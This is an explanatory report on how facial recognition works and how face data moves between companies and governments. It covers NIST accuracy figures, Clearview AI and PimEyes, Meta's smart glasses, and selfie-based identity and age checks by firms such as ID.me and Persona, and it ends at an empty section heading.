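# The trade in face data between companies and governments, and what it means for privacy

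## How a face becomes data that can be matched and sold

Facial recognition software compares pictures of faces and estimates whether they show the same person. It needs faces to compare against, and companies and public agencies have built very large collections of visa and passport photos, police mugshots, selfies that customers send to banks, and pictures copied from websites. There is now a market for access to these collections. Some companies sell police a way to identify strangers from photos, some governments let businesses check a customer's face against an official picture, and agencies share images with each other. The main privacy problem is reuse. People generally provide a photo of their face for one purpose, such as boarding a plane, and the same image can later be used for purposes they never heard of.

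Face recognition became good enough for this trade fairly recently. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), a study by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), dates the sharp rise in accuracy to about 2013, when developers began using deep neural networks (programs that learn patterns from large numbers of examples). The face tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 16 participants in 2013 and 99 in 2019. By October 2026, NIST's table for one-to-one matching listed 451 developers, according to *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a summary of the results by the vendor Neurotechnology.

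### From photo to match

A system first has to find a face in the picture, and it sometimes fails. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021), a NIST study of airline boarding by face, describes gate cameras that took a photo only after the passenger had moved away and come back. Once it finds a face, the system computes a face template, a list of numbers used in place of the face in every later comparison. The template comes from a neural network, which developers train on many photos of known people until it produces similar lists for photos of the same person and very different lists for photos of different people. The numbers do not correspond to anything a person would name, such as the width of a nose.

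The system compares two faces by measuring how close their lists of numbers are, which gives a similarity score. It reports a match if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system reject more genuine pairs. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly reports as matches, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between photos of the same person that it wrongly rejects. No threshold eliminates both errors, because some photos of the same person score lower than some photos of different people.

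Templates made by one developer's software generally don't work with another's. An operator that changes supplier therefore has to compute new templates from the original photos, which is a practical reason to keep the photos. Grother and colleagues advise buyers to write regular upgrades into their contracts, because newer algorithms did much better than older ones in their tests. An operator that follows this advice will want the photos for each upgrade.

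The same template can be used for verification or identification. Face verification checks whether a face belongs to the person it is claimed to be, and takes one comparison. Face identification finds out whose face it is by searching a gallery, the set of stored templates. An agency that computes a template from a visa photo can compare it with the traveller who presents the visa. It can also add the template to a gallery of millions and search that gallery with a snapshot of an unknown person. The two uses differ in who else is in the gallery, who may search it, and under what rules. An assurance that a system only verifies people therefore depends on rules that the operator can change without collecting any new photos. Mobile Fortify, a phone app that US immigration agents use to identify people they stop, grew out of this kind of change.

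Verification and identification are already hard to tell apart at the airport gate. In late 2018 the United States began a pilot in which departing passengers look into a camera instead of showing a boarding pass. The system identifies each passenger by searching a small gallery of everyone expected on the flight and taking the best match above the threshold. A passenger could easily mistake this for verification, a check that they are the person on the ticket, but they present no name, so the system has no particular person to compare the face with. The matching system, the Traveler Verification Service, belongs to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

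### What a bigger gallery does to errors

A search is more likely to return the wrong person when the gallery is large, so NIST measures errors in single comparisons separately from errors in whole searches. The false match rate applies to a single comparison, while the false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return someone.

The second can be calculated from the first. If the false match rate is f, one comparison with a stranger has probability 1 − f of producing no false match. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that none of the N comparisons in a gallery produces a false match is (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^N. When N × f is small, this is very nearly N × f. The table shows this chance for f = one in a million. Its last column gives the false match rate an operator would need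 to hold the chance of a false match to 1 in 3,333 per search, the level that Grother and colleagues used for airline boarding.

| Gallery size (N) | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one | False match rate needed for 1 in 3,333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (verification) | 0.000001 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 3,333 |
| 300 (a planeload) | 0.0003 | about 1 in 3,333 | 1 in 1 million |
| 42,000 (an airport checkpoint) | 0.042 | about 4% | 1 in 140 million |
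| 12 million (a NIST mugshot test) | 12 | above 99.99% | 1 in 40 billion |
| 1.2 billion | 1,200 | practically certain | 1 in 4 trillion |

In the bottom row, the number of false matches is more informative than the chance of getting at least one. A search of 1.2 billion faces at this setting would return about 1,200 strangers. If the person in the photo is also in the gallery, the correct match is one entry among them and may not be at the top of the list.

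The calculation assumes a fixed threshold and independent comparisons, but comparisons are only roughly independent because some faces closely resemble each other. Grother puts the share of Americans who are identical twins at 0.7%, and a search for one twin is far more likely to return the other than a random stranger. NIST (2022) gives a more general formula, with a separate false match rate for each combination of age, sex and country of birth, because error rates differ between groups. It also describes an algorithm whose false positives do not grow with the gallery as the formula predicts. The expected count, N × f, is more reliable than the probability because it holds as an average even when comparisons are not independent, provided f is the average rate for that gallery. But individual faces can differ widely from that average, with one drawing dozens of false matches and another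 none.

Operators normally raise the threshold as the gallery grows, which makes the software miss more matches. To measure this effect, Grother and colleagues built 567 simulated flights, each a gallery of 420 people with travel documents from the same part of the world, and searched them with 132,931 photos of departing travellers. They also tested galleries of 42,000, as at a central security checkpoint, and held false positives at 1 in 3,333 for both sizes. With one stored photo per person, the most accurate algorithm on the small galleries missed 0.13% of travellers there and 0.61% on the large ones. A weaker algorithm's miss rate rose from 2.02% to 31.93%; it dated from 2019. Grother and colleagues conclude that a hundredfold larger gallery does only modest harm. That is a fair description of the best software, but it is plainly wrong for some of the other algorithms.

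When the small galleries held an average of six earlier photos per traveller instead of one, the best algorithm's miss rate fell from 0.13% to 0.02%. This benefits passengers, but it also gives an agency a technical argument for keeping every picture it has taken of them.

The harm from a false match depends on the setting. In the boarding study, a rate of 1 in 3,333 means about one false match in every eight flights' worth of searches, and few people try to board the wrong plane. During airport visits in June 2019, a NIST researcher saw a gate camera accidentally capture airline staff and match them to passengers, an error that airline employees can correct on the spot. In an investigation, the operator may set no threshold, so the software always returns the closest candidates, however low their scores, even when the right person is not in the gallery. Avoiding a false match then depends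 entirely on the person who reviews the list.

### How accurate the software is now

The most recent figures for one-to-one matching come from NIST's tables, as taken by Neurotechnology on 19 October 2026. The company sells face recognition and took part in the tests, but it reports the best and median results as well as its own. Each row below gives the share of pairs of photos of the same person that the software rejected at a fixed false match rate.

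| Photos compared | False match rate | Best algorithm | Median algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in 1 million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Border photo with border photo | 1 in 1 million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo with kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

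The best algorithm performs much better than the median one on everything except mugshots, so a buyer cannot assume that "NIST-tested" software performs as well as the top-ranked software. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that in the spring 2026 update, a newcomer ranked 112th on border photos failed to match 1.08% of pairs showing the same person, about four times the current best rate.

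The newest one-to-many results are harder to determine. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a large French supplier to governments, announced in August that it had come first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one against 12 million identities. It also reported over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when searching visa and border photos. The announcement gives no error rates, but older reports do. In July 2024, ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported a miss rate of 0.15% for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. In February 2023, Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that an IDEMIA algorithm had correctly matched 99.88% in the 12-million mugshot test. These figures do not show that accuracy declined, since a miss rate depends on the photos, the gallery and the threshold. Comparisons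 over time are also unreliable because NIST paused its face tests in August 2025 to bring in new datasets, as Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported.

Progress on the easiest photos may be close to its limit. In the talk *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025), chief scientist of the vendor ROC, showed that one-to-one accuracy on mugshots was largely unchanged over three years. He wondered whether the remaining errors come from identical twins, bad photos or mislabelled records, in which case better software would not remove them. He also argued that one-to-one tests should measure how often software misses a true match when the false match rate is set at one in 10 million or one in 100 million. The arithmetic of searching large galleries supports him, because results at one in 100,000 show little about how software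 will perform against millions of faces.

The people in all of these photos were standing still, or nearly still, for a camera. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) links its low error rates to mugshots taken with a cooperative subject and an attendant present. Visa photos are mostly frontal and sharp. For border photos, an officer points a webcam at the traveller, and strong light from behind often leaves the face dark. Kiosk photos are taken without an operator. Many show the face tilted downward, some cut part of it off, and some include other people in the background. These flaws in kiosk photos raise the best algorithm's miss rate about seventeenfold over mugshots at the same false match rate, and the median algorithm's about thirtyfold.

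A photo of a stranger in the street usually has the kiosk's faults and more, because the subject is not trying to help. NIST studies such images in a separate video programme, which *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) describes as one-to-many search on non-cooperative people. Street searches fail less often than they did ten years ago. Klare reports that several algorithms put the right person first about 95% of the time when they searched 1.6 million people with a profile view, though he adds that even a profile mugshot is a controlled photo. Mugshot results therefore don't show how accurate a street search is.

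### What changes hands

Buyers in this market usually pay for an answer to a query, and less often for the images. The buyer submits a photo and receives a yes or no, a score, a name, or a list of candidates. Sellers have good reason to prefer this, because they can keep selling answers from the same image collection, while a customer with a copy of it could stop paying and become a competitor. Clearview AI, for example, sells police the ability to search photos it copied from the web.

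Selling answers keeps the gallery in one place, but privacy risks remain. A yes or no about a named customer reveals little, but a search can also put a name to an unknown face, which reveals a great deal even if no stored photo leaves the seller's servers. Searching also transfers data, because whoever runs the search receives the buyer's photo and may be able to keep it.

Face data moves between companies and governments in four directions, two of which occur at the airport gate. The photo goes from company to government when a camera at an airline's gate photographs a passenger and CBP's service searches for a match. If the search fails, CBP still has the boarding photo, but without a name attached. The result then goes from government to company. If there is a match, the airline can admit the passenger without a boarding pass, and CBP records the departure for its own purposes. Airline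 staff do not normally see the list of candidates behind the match.

GAO describes data brokers, which sell other companies access to data sets they already hold, and data consultants, which assemble sets of face images to order. The consultants' trade is one of the cases where the images themselves are sold. Images also moved between public bodies in May 2019, when the DHS office that manages biometric records gave NIST photos from border crossings. Grother and colleagues built their simulated flights from this collection, using 825,976 arrival photos of 122,387 people. Travellers' photos were thus used to test commercial algorithms, though the developers did not receive them, because NIST does not share its test sets and runs the software that companies submit. Nothing in NIST's account suggests that anyone paid for the airport matches or the test photos, but transfers of face data can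 matter for privacy even when no one pays for them.

### Why a face is not like a password

A face scan can open accounts and phones as a password does, but a face isn't secret. Any camera in the street can capture it, and most people have photos of themselves online, so somebody can collect it at a distance, without the person's help or knowledge. A face also links a person's records across services. Anyone who obtains photos from two unrelated databases can compute templates from both and match them, even if the databases share no names or account numbers. People can prevent this kind of matching with passwords by choosing a different one for each service, so that a list stolen from one shop is no use for finding the same customers at another.

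Faces also change slowly enough to be matched over many years. NIST lists permanence among the desirable traits of a biometric, and operators benefit from it because a gallery that went out of date every few years would be expensive to maintain. In the mugshot results, the best algorithm missed only 0.19% of genuine pairs even when the two photos were taken at least twelve years apart. For the person in the photo, this permanence means that a leaked copy can still be used to identify them years later. A bank that loses its customers' passwords can make them all choose new ones the same day, but it has no such fix for lost photos. It can delete the old templates and compute new ones with different software, but anyone with a copy of the photos can compute new templates too.

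## Search engines built from scraped photos

A company can build a gallery without cameras or customers by scraping, the automated copying of images and text from websites. Clearview AI, a New York company that sells face search to police, says it has scraped the largest known collection of faces. PimEyes runs a similar search engine for the general public.

### From a public page to a list of links

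Clearview's software copies photos from public web pages. Its sources include social media, news sites and the payment app Venmo, according to National Law Review, and mugshot websites, according to the company's product description on the police trade site Police1. The software computes a template from each face and keeps a link to the page. To identify someone, an officer uploads a picture, such as a frame from a security camera. The software computes a template from that picture, compares it with the gallery and returns the matching photos with their links. *In re* (Hamilton, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion in a privacy lawsuit against the company, describes the same process and says that a search returns all the other photos of the person in the database. In practice, the software can return only the photos it matches, and some of those may show other people.

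The links are more useful to an officer than the photos, because the officer already knows what the person looks like. A linked page may give the person's name, or the names of the people standing next to them. Hamilton points out that a search can also expose personal relationships and political and religious affiliations. For example, a picture on a church's website suggests a religion, and one from a rally suggests a party. If one page names the person, the officer can attach that name to all the other results, including pages whose writers deliberately left it out.

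Fortune (2020) explained that police could use these pages to build a profile of a suspect, and Clearview promises "associations, relationships and hidden networks" in its text on Police1. People who post nothing can also appear in the results, because friends, employers and newspapers post pictures of them. Some searches find no matches. One officer told BuzzFeed News that he had tried the software on his own photos and got none, when the company claimed to have about 3 billion images.

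In October 2021, Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, said the company was also developing tools to sharpen blurred photos and fill in the part of a face behind a mask, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Software that fills in a hidden mouth and chin guesses their shape from other people's faces, so part of the resulting template is not based on the person's own face.

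### How large the gallery has become

Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, gives the newest figure as more than 70 billion images, over twenty times the figure from early 2020.

| Date of figure | Images | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 3 billion | Fortune |
| October 2021 | more than 10 billion | Ton-That, in IAPP |
| March 2022 | more than 20 billion | Biometric Update |
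| Undated | more than 30 billion | Clearview's text on Police1 |
| After March 2025 | more than 60 billion | National Law Review |
| September 2026 | more than 70 billion | Biometric Update |

Most of these figures seem to come from Clearview, and they are counts of images, not people. With only about 8 billion people in the world, a gallery of 70 billion images must include many pictures of some of them. Extra pictures make a person easier to find, as Grother and colleagues saw in their boarding tests, and each one can provide another link.

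At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 70 billion images would produce about 70,000 false matches. An operator can hide most of these by showing only the closest few matches, but a stranger can still be among them. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* summarises a court filing about a Minnesota protest investigation in which homeland security investigators searched Clearview and got back pictures of the wrong people. Those pictures ended up linked to the defendant in DHS databases.

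### From shops to government agencies

Clearview tried other uses for its software before it became a police supplier. Ton-That said in an interview for Biometric Update's *Clearview CEO pitches developer focus as key to Consent facial recognition success* that the company first tried it on alerts from security cameras and on controlling entry to buildings. Hamilton writes that Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. The department store chain Macy's was a customer. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit also say that Clearview gave access to political allies, including members of Congress.

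Police adopted Clearview quickly, and often informally. IAPP's *BuzzFeed News investigation reveals law enforcement use of Clearview AI* (2021) reports that more than 7,000 people at 1,803 US public bodies had run searches, including at public schools and state healthcare organisations as well as police forces. Heads of agencies often didn't know that their staff were using the tool. Some staff searched for protesters, and some for their own friends and family. According to The Star (2022), Clearview said in February 2022 that it had 3,100 customers, but Ton-That said many were only trying the product. Trial accounts make the customer count a poor guide to revenue, but a trial search reveals as much about the person in the photo as a paid one.

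A lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reduced Clearview's business with private customers. Under a settlement of May 2022, Clearview may not give private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA, the Illinois law that requires companies to tell people in writing before collecting their biometric data. Two weeks later, Reuters' *Clearview AI's facial recognition tool coming to apps, schools* (2022) reported that the company was expanding sales of its software to businesses. One product, Clearview Consent, lets a business check identities by running the matching algorithm on its own customers' photos, without using the scraped database.

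Hamilton writes that since that settlement at the latest, only federal and state agencies and their contractors have been customers for the database. Some buy through resellers. Biometric Update found procurement records showing that the US Army's special forces headquarters ordered five licences this way in March 2026 for $78,750, or $15,750 each. The settlement narrowed who can search the database but did little to limit the photos in it, and the number of photos has more than tripled since.

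### From a match to a profile

An officer with a list of links still has to read the pages for information about the person. Clearview is now trying to automate that work. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes an experimental tool that extends a face search into research on someone's online identity, background and associates. Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, calls the tool InquiryIQ.

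The tool starts from a possible identification in an ordinary Clearview search. An AI agent takes information from the results, such as a name, a location or demographic details, and searches the web for more. It looks for aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates, then organises its findings for the investigator. Clearview calls the tool an "analyst assistant" that takes over repetitive research, and says a person would have to verify the results. In September 2026 the company was still testing it and had not released it to police.

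Clearview also argues that automation could leave clearer records of how investigators found things. This is an advantage if agencies keep the records and let defence lawyers see them, because an officer who browses by hand may leave no usable trail. But the slowness of the work has also protected people. An agency might research everyone at a demonstration if each face took minutes rather than hours. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, described a similar time saving in tools that the FBI already buys, noting in a passage quoted by Biometric Update that users no longer have to visit and search individual websites by hand.

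Mistakes may also become harder to notice. Gulf News warns that an agent could combine facts about different people into one convincing profile. A wrong face match at the start is a worse problem, because everything the agent then finds may be true of someone else. An officer could confirm the address and the employer and still have the wrong person. To catch the error, the officer needs to compare the two faces, but a detailed profile gives them reasons to stop doubting the match.

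### Face search open to the public

PimEyes offers private individuals the kind of search that Clearview now reserves for government. Michigan Public (2023) reports that the company presents its service as a way for people to monitor their own presence online. That use is plausible, since someone whose former partner has published intimate pictures, for instance, could look for copies on sites they had never heard of.

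A face search engine receives the same input, a photo of a face, whether users search for themselves or for a stranger. An operator could tell these apart by making users take a live selfie and comparing it with the uploaded photo. Michigan Public describes controversy over stalkers using PimEyes, which suggests the site had no effective check of this kind in 2023. The same report says PimEyes had collected countless images of children and added pictures of dead people without permission. PimEyes had blocked access from 27 countries, but this doesn't protect someone whose stalker lives in a country where the site is still available.

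Some of the hits that Michigan Public examined showed people unconnected with the search. A police force can at least require a second officer to review a match and keep a record, but a member of the public has no such procedure and may post the first name that comes up. Kashmir Hill, the journalist who first exposed Clearview, gives the example of a passenger who is bumped into, photographs the person responsible, finds out who they are and calls them out by name.

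Opting out of face search is awkward because the operator has to recognise people to exclude them. Each person must supply a clear photo, and the operator must keep some version of it, normally a template, to catch pictures it scrapes later. The ACLU settlement required Clearview to run an opt-out programme, but only for Illinois residents. An opt-out also covers just one company and leaves the original pages online. Michigan Public expected imitators of PimEyes to multiply, and each would need a separate request.

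### Face search in smart glasses

In 2024 two Harvard students used Meta's camera glasses to capture the faces of passers-by automatically and run them through face search engines, including PimEyes. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026) mentions the project. The students did not need to build their own gallery of faces, because anyone could use the search engines. Anyone could also buy the glasses, so a manufacturer cannot prevent this use just by leaving face recognition out of its product.

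Meta considered adding face recognition to its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped the idea for technical and ethical reasons. That year it also shut down face recognition on Facebook and deleted more than a billion stored templates, according to Digital Trends. Meta later revived the plan for the glasses as Name Tag. In an internal memo obtained by the New York Times, it proposed launching the feature in a "dynamic political environment", when it expected its critics in civil society to be busy with other concerns. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) explains that engineers considered two versions, one that would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms and another with a wider reach.

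These versions affect strangers very differently. With a gallery of friends, wearers get the names of people they have already met, while a gallery that includes strangers would give them roughly what the students built.

In June 2026 WIRED found face-recognition code in the app for Meta's smart glasses. People have downloaded the app more than 50 million times, and core parts of the code had been in it since January. Horne (2026) notes in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that Meta did not appear to have switched the feature on and said it was only exploring the technology. The code could turn faces into templates, compare them with a database on the wearer's phone and alert the wearer to a match. It also stored unrecognised faces on the phone, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*.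 If Meta had activated the feature in that form, wearers would have collected face data from people who had never used a Meta product, even if the database had been restricted to friends.

The code disappeared with an update on 5 June, a day after WIRED's report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had analysed the app and confirmed that the code was there, and it found the features gone after the update. Meta denied that the timing was related to the report.

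Meta has not clearly given up on facial recognition in its glasses. In August, Tom's Guide's *Meta files patent for AI facial recognition glasses* reported an application for glasses that identify people nearby and record automatically, though companies patent many things they never sell. Meta's published safeguards deal mainly with secret filming. *AI glasses reveal widening gap between Meta’s privacy safeguards and AI ambitions* (Kimery, 2026) reports new measures against tampering, which followed news that hobbyists were disabling the light that shows when the glasses are recording. Even when the light works, bystanders can't tell from it whether software is also looking up their names.

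### The argument over public photos

Clearview's main defence is that it searches only what people can already see. In a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Ton-That describes the product as "after-the-fact searching of public information" and says that it can greatly reduce child exploitation and other serious crimes. He also cites national security and Ukraine's wartime use of face recognition. The court record gives some support to the point about public information, since the plaintiffs in Hamilton's case don't allege that Clearview hacked any site or tricked anyone into handing over a photo. Supporters can add that a search may help to clear an innocent suspect, for example by identifying an unknown witness in a video.

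Critics usually reply that someone who posts a photo for friends has not posted it for a searchable index of faces. Before face search, anyone could open a public holiday album, but a stranger who had only seen its owner in the street had no way to find it. Clearview made it possible to find the album from the owner's face alone, after the owner had decided what to post. Making the account private does not delete copies that scrapers have already taken. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain, quoted by IAPP, objected to a world in which "any photo of you is forevermore linked to your identity". The ACLU's *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign* called the tool reckless and invasive.

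The reply is most persuasive for photos that have no name attached or that other people posted. It is less persuasive for a professional portrait on a company website, because the subject wants strangers to find it. Even then, the subject expected people to find it by searching for the name or the company, and a face index also lets someone who knows neither find it.

The argument from solved crimes doesn't depend on the photos being public. It justifies searches by investigators of serious crimes, but it does little to justify PimEyes or glasses that name people at a party. It also depends on the "strong safeguards" that Ton-That mentions. In 2021, BuzzFeed News uncovered searches for friends and family, which show that many agencies lacked such safeguards then. Ton-That asks for regulation that would protect the uses he defends. Those rules would have to control who searches and why, because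 an officer can use the same gallery to identify an abused child or a former girlfriend.

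## Companies that check selfies against identity documents

Identity-verification companies get face images from people who take selfies, usually because a bank, a social network or a government website has told them to, whereas Clearview and PimEyes collect faces without asking the people pictured. Each identity check also links the face to a name, a date of birth and an official document, which a scraped photo rarely does. These companies include ID.me, a Virginia firm that verifies people for US public agencies; Persona, a San Francisco firm that runs checks for LinkedIn and Indeed; and Yoti, a British company best known for age checks.

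### From the document to the result

A check usually starts with a photo of a passport or driving licence. Software reads the printed details and looks for signs of forgery. If the document has a chip, the phone may read that too, as Persona's *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026) allows. Some companies also look for stolen documents. Entrust, which owns the verification firm Onfido, compares the image with identities that have leaked or otherwise become public, according to its *Identity Verification Services Product Privacy Notice*.

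The user then takes a selfie or a short video. A liveness check tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, for example by asking the user to turn their head. If the user passes, the software compares their face one-to-one with the portrait on the document.

A match means that the person holding the phone looks like the person on the document. The document could still be a good forgery with the fraudster's own portrait, so companies check other records too. Under its *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), Persona may consult credit bureaus, phone networks, utility companies, postal address databases, national identity registries and social media. It also records how long the user takes and whether they copy and paste, because people usually type their own names. National Taxpayers Union's *IRS Has Yet to Resolve Identity Verification Concerns with Direct File* points out that ID.me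 requires access to the user's credit profile.

Finally, the client gets a result. Yoti sends a report on its checks, which it calls a recommendation, and leaves the decision to the client, according to its *Identity Verification* notice. ID.me shows users the information that the client will receive, and they press "Allow" to release it. ID.me's *Verifying ID with Self Service* (2025) adds that people who cannot finish alone may have to join a video call with an agent.

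Several companies may handle a single check, even one for a government service. For GOV.UK One Login, the British government's sign-in service, iProov checks faces, with Veriff as its subcontractor, and the credit agency Experian supplies a fraud score, according to Biometric Update's *UK lays out privacy policy for One Login identity verification*.

### What the companies keep

Verification companies mostly act on a client's instructions, and the client decides how long they keep the data. The retention limits below come from Persona's two notices, the One Login notice and Yoti's *US Biometrics Policy*. The ID.me limits come from GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025) and Biometric Update's *IRS proposal could turn taxpayer facial verification into long-term fraud database*.

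| Check | How long the company may keep face data |
|---|---|
| Persona or Yoti, age estimate from a selfie alone | Until there is a result |
| Persona, identity check for a client | Up to three years after the user's last interaction, as the client instructs |
| Persona, where it shares control with a partner | Up to three years after the last interaction; two for Colorado residents |
| Yoti, identity check | Until the check ends, or up to three years if the client asks |
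| ID.me, for the US tax agency | 24 to 48 hours |
| ID.me, for other clients | As the client requires, up to 36 months unless there is a subpoena, warrant or similar reason |
| GOV.UK One Login | 30 days |

The same company may delete a face within seconds for one client and keep it for three years for another, so users can infer little from the brand about how long their data will be kept. The figures are also upper limits, which don't show what clients choose. Outsiders rarely get to check that data is deleted, but the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), inspected an ID.me facility and reviewed its deletion code, and GAO reports that ID.me passed.

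Persona's three-year limit applies to "scan data", its term for the face geometry it extracts. A looser rule covers the photos. Persona deletes the face template after each verification, but Persona Wallet, an account that lets people reuse a completed check, can still hold the selfie and the image of the document. The company says that it cannot read these images until the user signs in. Wallet users' privacy depends mostly on that encryption, because deleting a template does little if a new one can be made from the saved selfie.

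### Estimating an age

Age checks often use the same companies and phone cameras as identity checks, but estimating an age is a different task from verifying an identity. A neural network estimates the user's age from the selfie, without a name, a document or a second face for comparison. Yoti argued in 2021 that its software uses no biometric facial geometry and doesn't recognise returning users, as Biometric Update's *Yoti says no biometric data in age estimation tech* reported. Persona says it does extract facial geometry to estimate age, but of a kind that cannot single anyone out. With either company, the user's privacy depends on what happens to the photo afterwards.

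The estimates are imprecise, so a site with an age limit of 18 can admit only people who look clearly older and ask the others for more proof. Yoti may ask for an identity document when its software isn't confident enough, according to Comparitech's *What is Yoti age verification?*. A 19-year-old is therefore much more likely than a 50-year-old to have to show a document, although both have a right to use the site. Persona's age service can also draw on phone carriers and credit bureaus, so a company that claims to check only age may be doing anything from taking a selfie that it deletes at once to running something close to a full identity check.

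### Why the checks are spreading

Anti-money-laundering laws require banks and other financial firms to identify their customers. In its *Biometrics Policy*, the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken cites these laws as its legal basis for processing customers' faces in the EU and the UK. The laws generally require reliable identification without specifying a method, and a selfie is a cheap way to identify someone who never visits a branch.

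Public benefits moved online quickly during the pandemic. *Face Value*, a law review article (Corbit, 2023), recounts that unemployment claims in the United States soared in 2020 while offices were shut, and many state agencies turned to face checks. In 2021, Congress ordered the IRS to open an online portal for advance child tax credits as soon as it could. The IRS told GAO that it bought ID.me's services through an existing Treasury purchasing agreement because this was quicker.

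Fraud has also become more convincing. Older systems asked questions about a person's past, such as a former address, but data breaches have given criminals many of the answers. In a public comment to NIST, Turbeville describes a fraudster who registers a phone number to stolen personal details and uses AI to generate a high-quality fake licence. The IRS's filters flagged roughly 7.5 million returns for identity-theft screening in 2024 and 2025. Victims can wait a long time for help. Kimery (2026) reported in *IRS weighs AI triage for identity theft backlog nearing 257,000 cases* that the agency had nearly 257,000 unresolved cases.

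Because of age laws, these companies now also check people who are not applying for anything. Since July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required effective age checks on sites that carry pornography. Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep out under-16s since December 2025. In the United States, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-check law for pornography sites in June 2025, and many other states have similar laws.

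The firmest growth figures come from US government services, though they count accounts and logins, not selfies. GAO wrote in June 2025 that over 100 million people had signed up for Login.gov, the federal government's sign-in service. Login.gov had over 180 million users by October 2026, according to a letter from two senators described in *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire* (Bracken, 2026). *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale* (Kimery, 2026) reports that Social Security had reached 105 million online accounts by September 2026, with Login.gov and ID.me central to access.

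The IRS committed $234.7 million to ID.me's licences and support between June 2021 and April 2025, and in January 2026 it awarded the company a contract worth more than $1 billion without competing bids. Nobody can calculate a price per check from these sums. People used the agency's online services more than 150 million times between June 2021 and November 2024, but the IRS pays only when ID.me successfully verifies someone, and most visits by a returning user need no new check.

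### The tax agency's retreat in 2022

In January 2020 the IRS concluded that Login.gov could not check identities remotely at the level it needed. In July, NIST confirmed that the federal standard called for a biometric comparison. Treasury officials told GAO that ID.me was the only certified supplier when the IRS began using it in 2021. Late that year the IRS announced on its login page that by summer 2022 taxpayers would need ID.me to see their records online, according to Krebs on Security's *IRS To Ditch Biometric Requirement for Online Access* (2022).

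Senators soon objected that ID.me, as a private company, was not subject to the Privacy Act or the Freedom of Information Act as far as they knew, according to Biometric Update's *Controversy continues for ID.me with inferred citizenship confusion*. In January 2022 ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, defended the company in a public statement, saying that it compared faces one-to-one and did not use one-to-many recognition. Two days later he wrote on LinkedIn that ID.me also ran a one-to-many check on selfies for some government programmes, to catch thieves who enrolled under many names.

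Users could not have noticed the second check, because both checks used the same selfie. EPIC, a privacy group that had campaigned against the plan, accused ID.me in *IRS Ends Plan to Force Individuals to Submit to Face Verification* (2022) of misleading the public about how much face recognition it used.

The IRS backed down on 7 February. Krebs on Security's *IRS: Selfies Now Optional, Biometric Data to Be Deleted* reported that later that month the agency let taxpayers choose a live video interview instead of a face scan, and said that ID.me would delete the biometric data it already held. But Biometric Update's *ID.me offers selfie deletion following biometric backlash* noted that some users had waited hours for a video call.

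The IRS dropped the compulsory selfie but kept ID.me, which was still its only supplier for these checks in early 2025. Many critics wanted the agency to use Login.gov, but the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs it, was then refusing to deploy face recognition before a rigorous review. In 2023, GSA's inspector general found that GSA had misled other agencies about whether Login.gov met the standard. Login.gov was certified only in October 2024.

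### ID.me and Login.gov in 2026

*Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026), an Office of Management and Budget memo of 31 August, requires agencies to offer Login.gov on public websites where individuals sign in, and to use it to verify identities unless they determine that it does not meet a service's particular needs. Agencies may keep other providers for people whom Login.gov serves badly, or to spare a large group of existing users from switching. Kimery (2026) reports in *White House makes Login.gov mandate final with two-year governmentwide rollout* that the most heavily used public services have a year to comply. Login.gov has also begun to accept driving licences stored on a phone, Robles (2026) reports in *Login.gov is now accepting mobile driver’s licenses*.

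In late October, two months after the memo, the Treasury did the opposite and began requiring ID.me for TreasuryDirect, the only electronic platform for buying and redeeming US savings bonds. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked for a delay until after the 2027 tax deadline, arguing that most of these bonds belong to older people who may struggle with the change. ID.me replied that it gives TreasuryDirect no biometric data and that the data is "not matched against outside databases". This wording does not rule out a search of ID.me's own stored faces, the kind of search Hall acknowledged in 2022.

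Sources disagree on how much choice taxpayers have. The IRS told Bracken that people can use either service, but the senators wrote that the agency still tells taxpayers they need ID.me for most accounts. In June, PPC Land's *IRS forces Americans to use ID.me* described an IRS page that covered individual, business and tax professional accounts. People who refused ID.me could write, call or visit an office.

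### How one check supplies others

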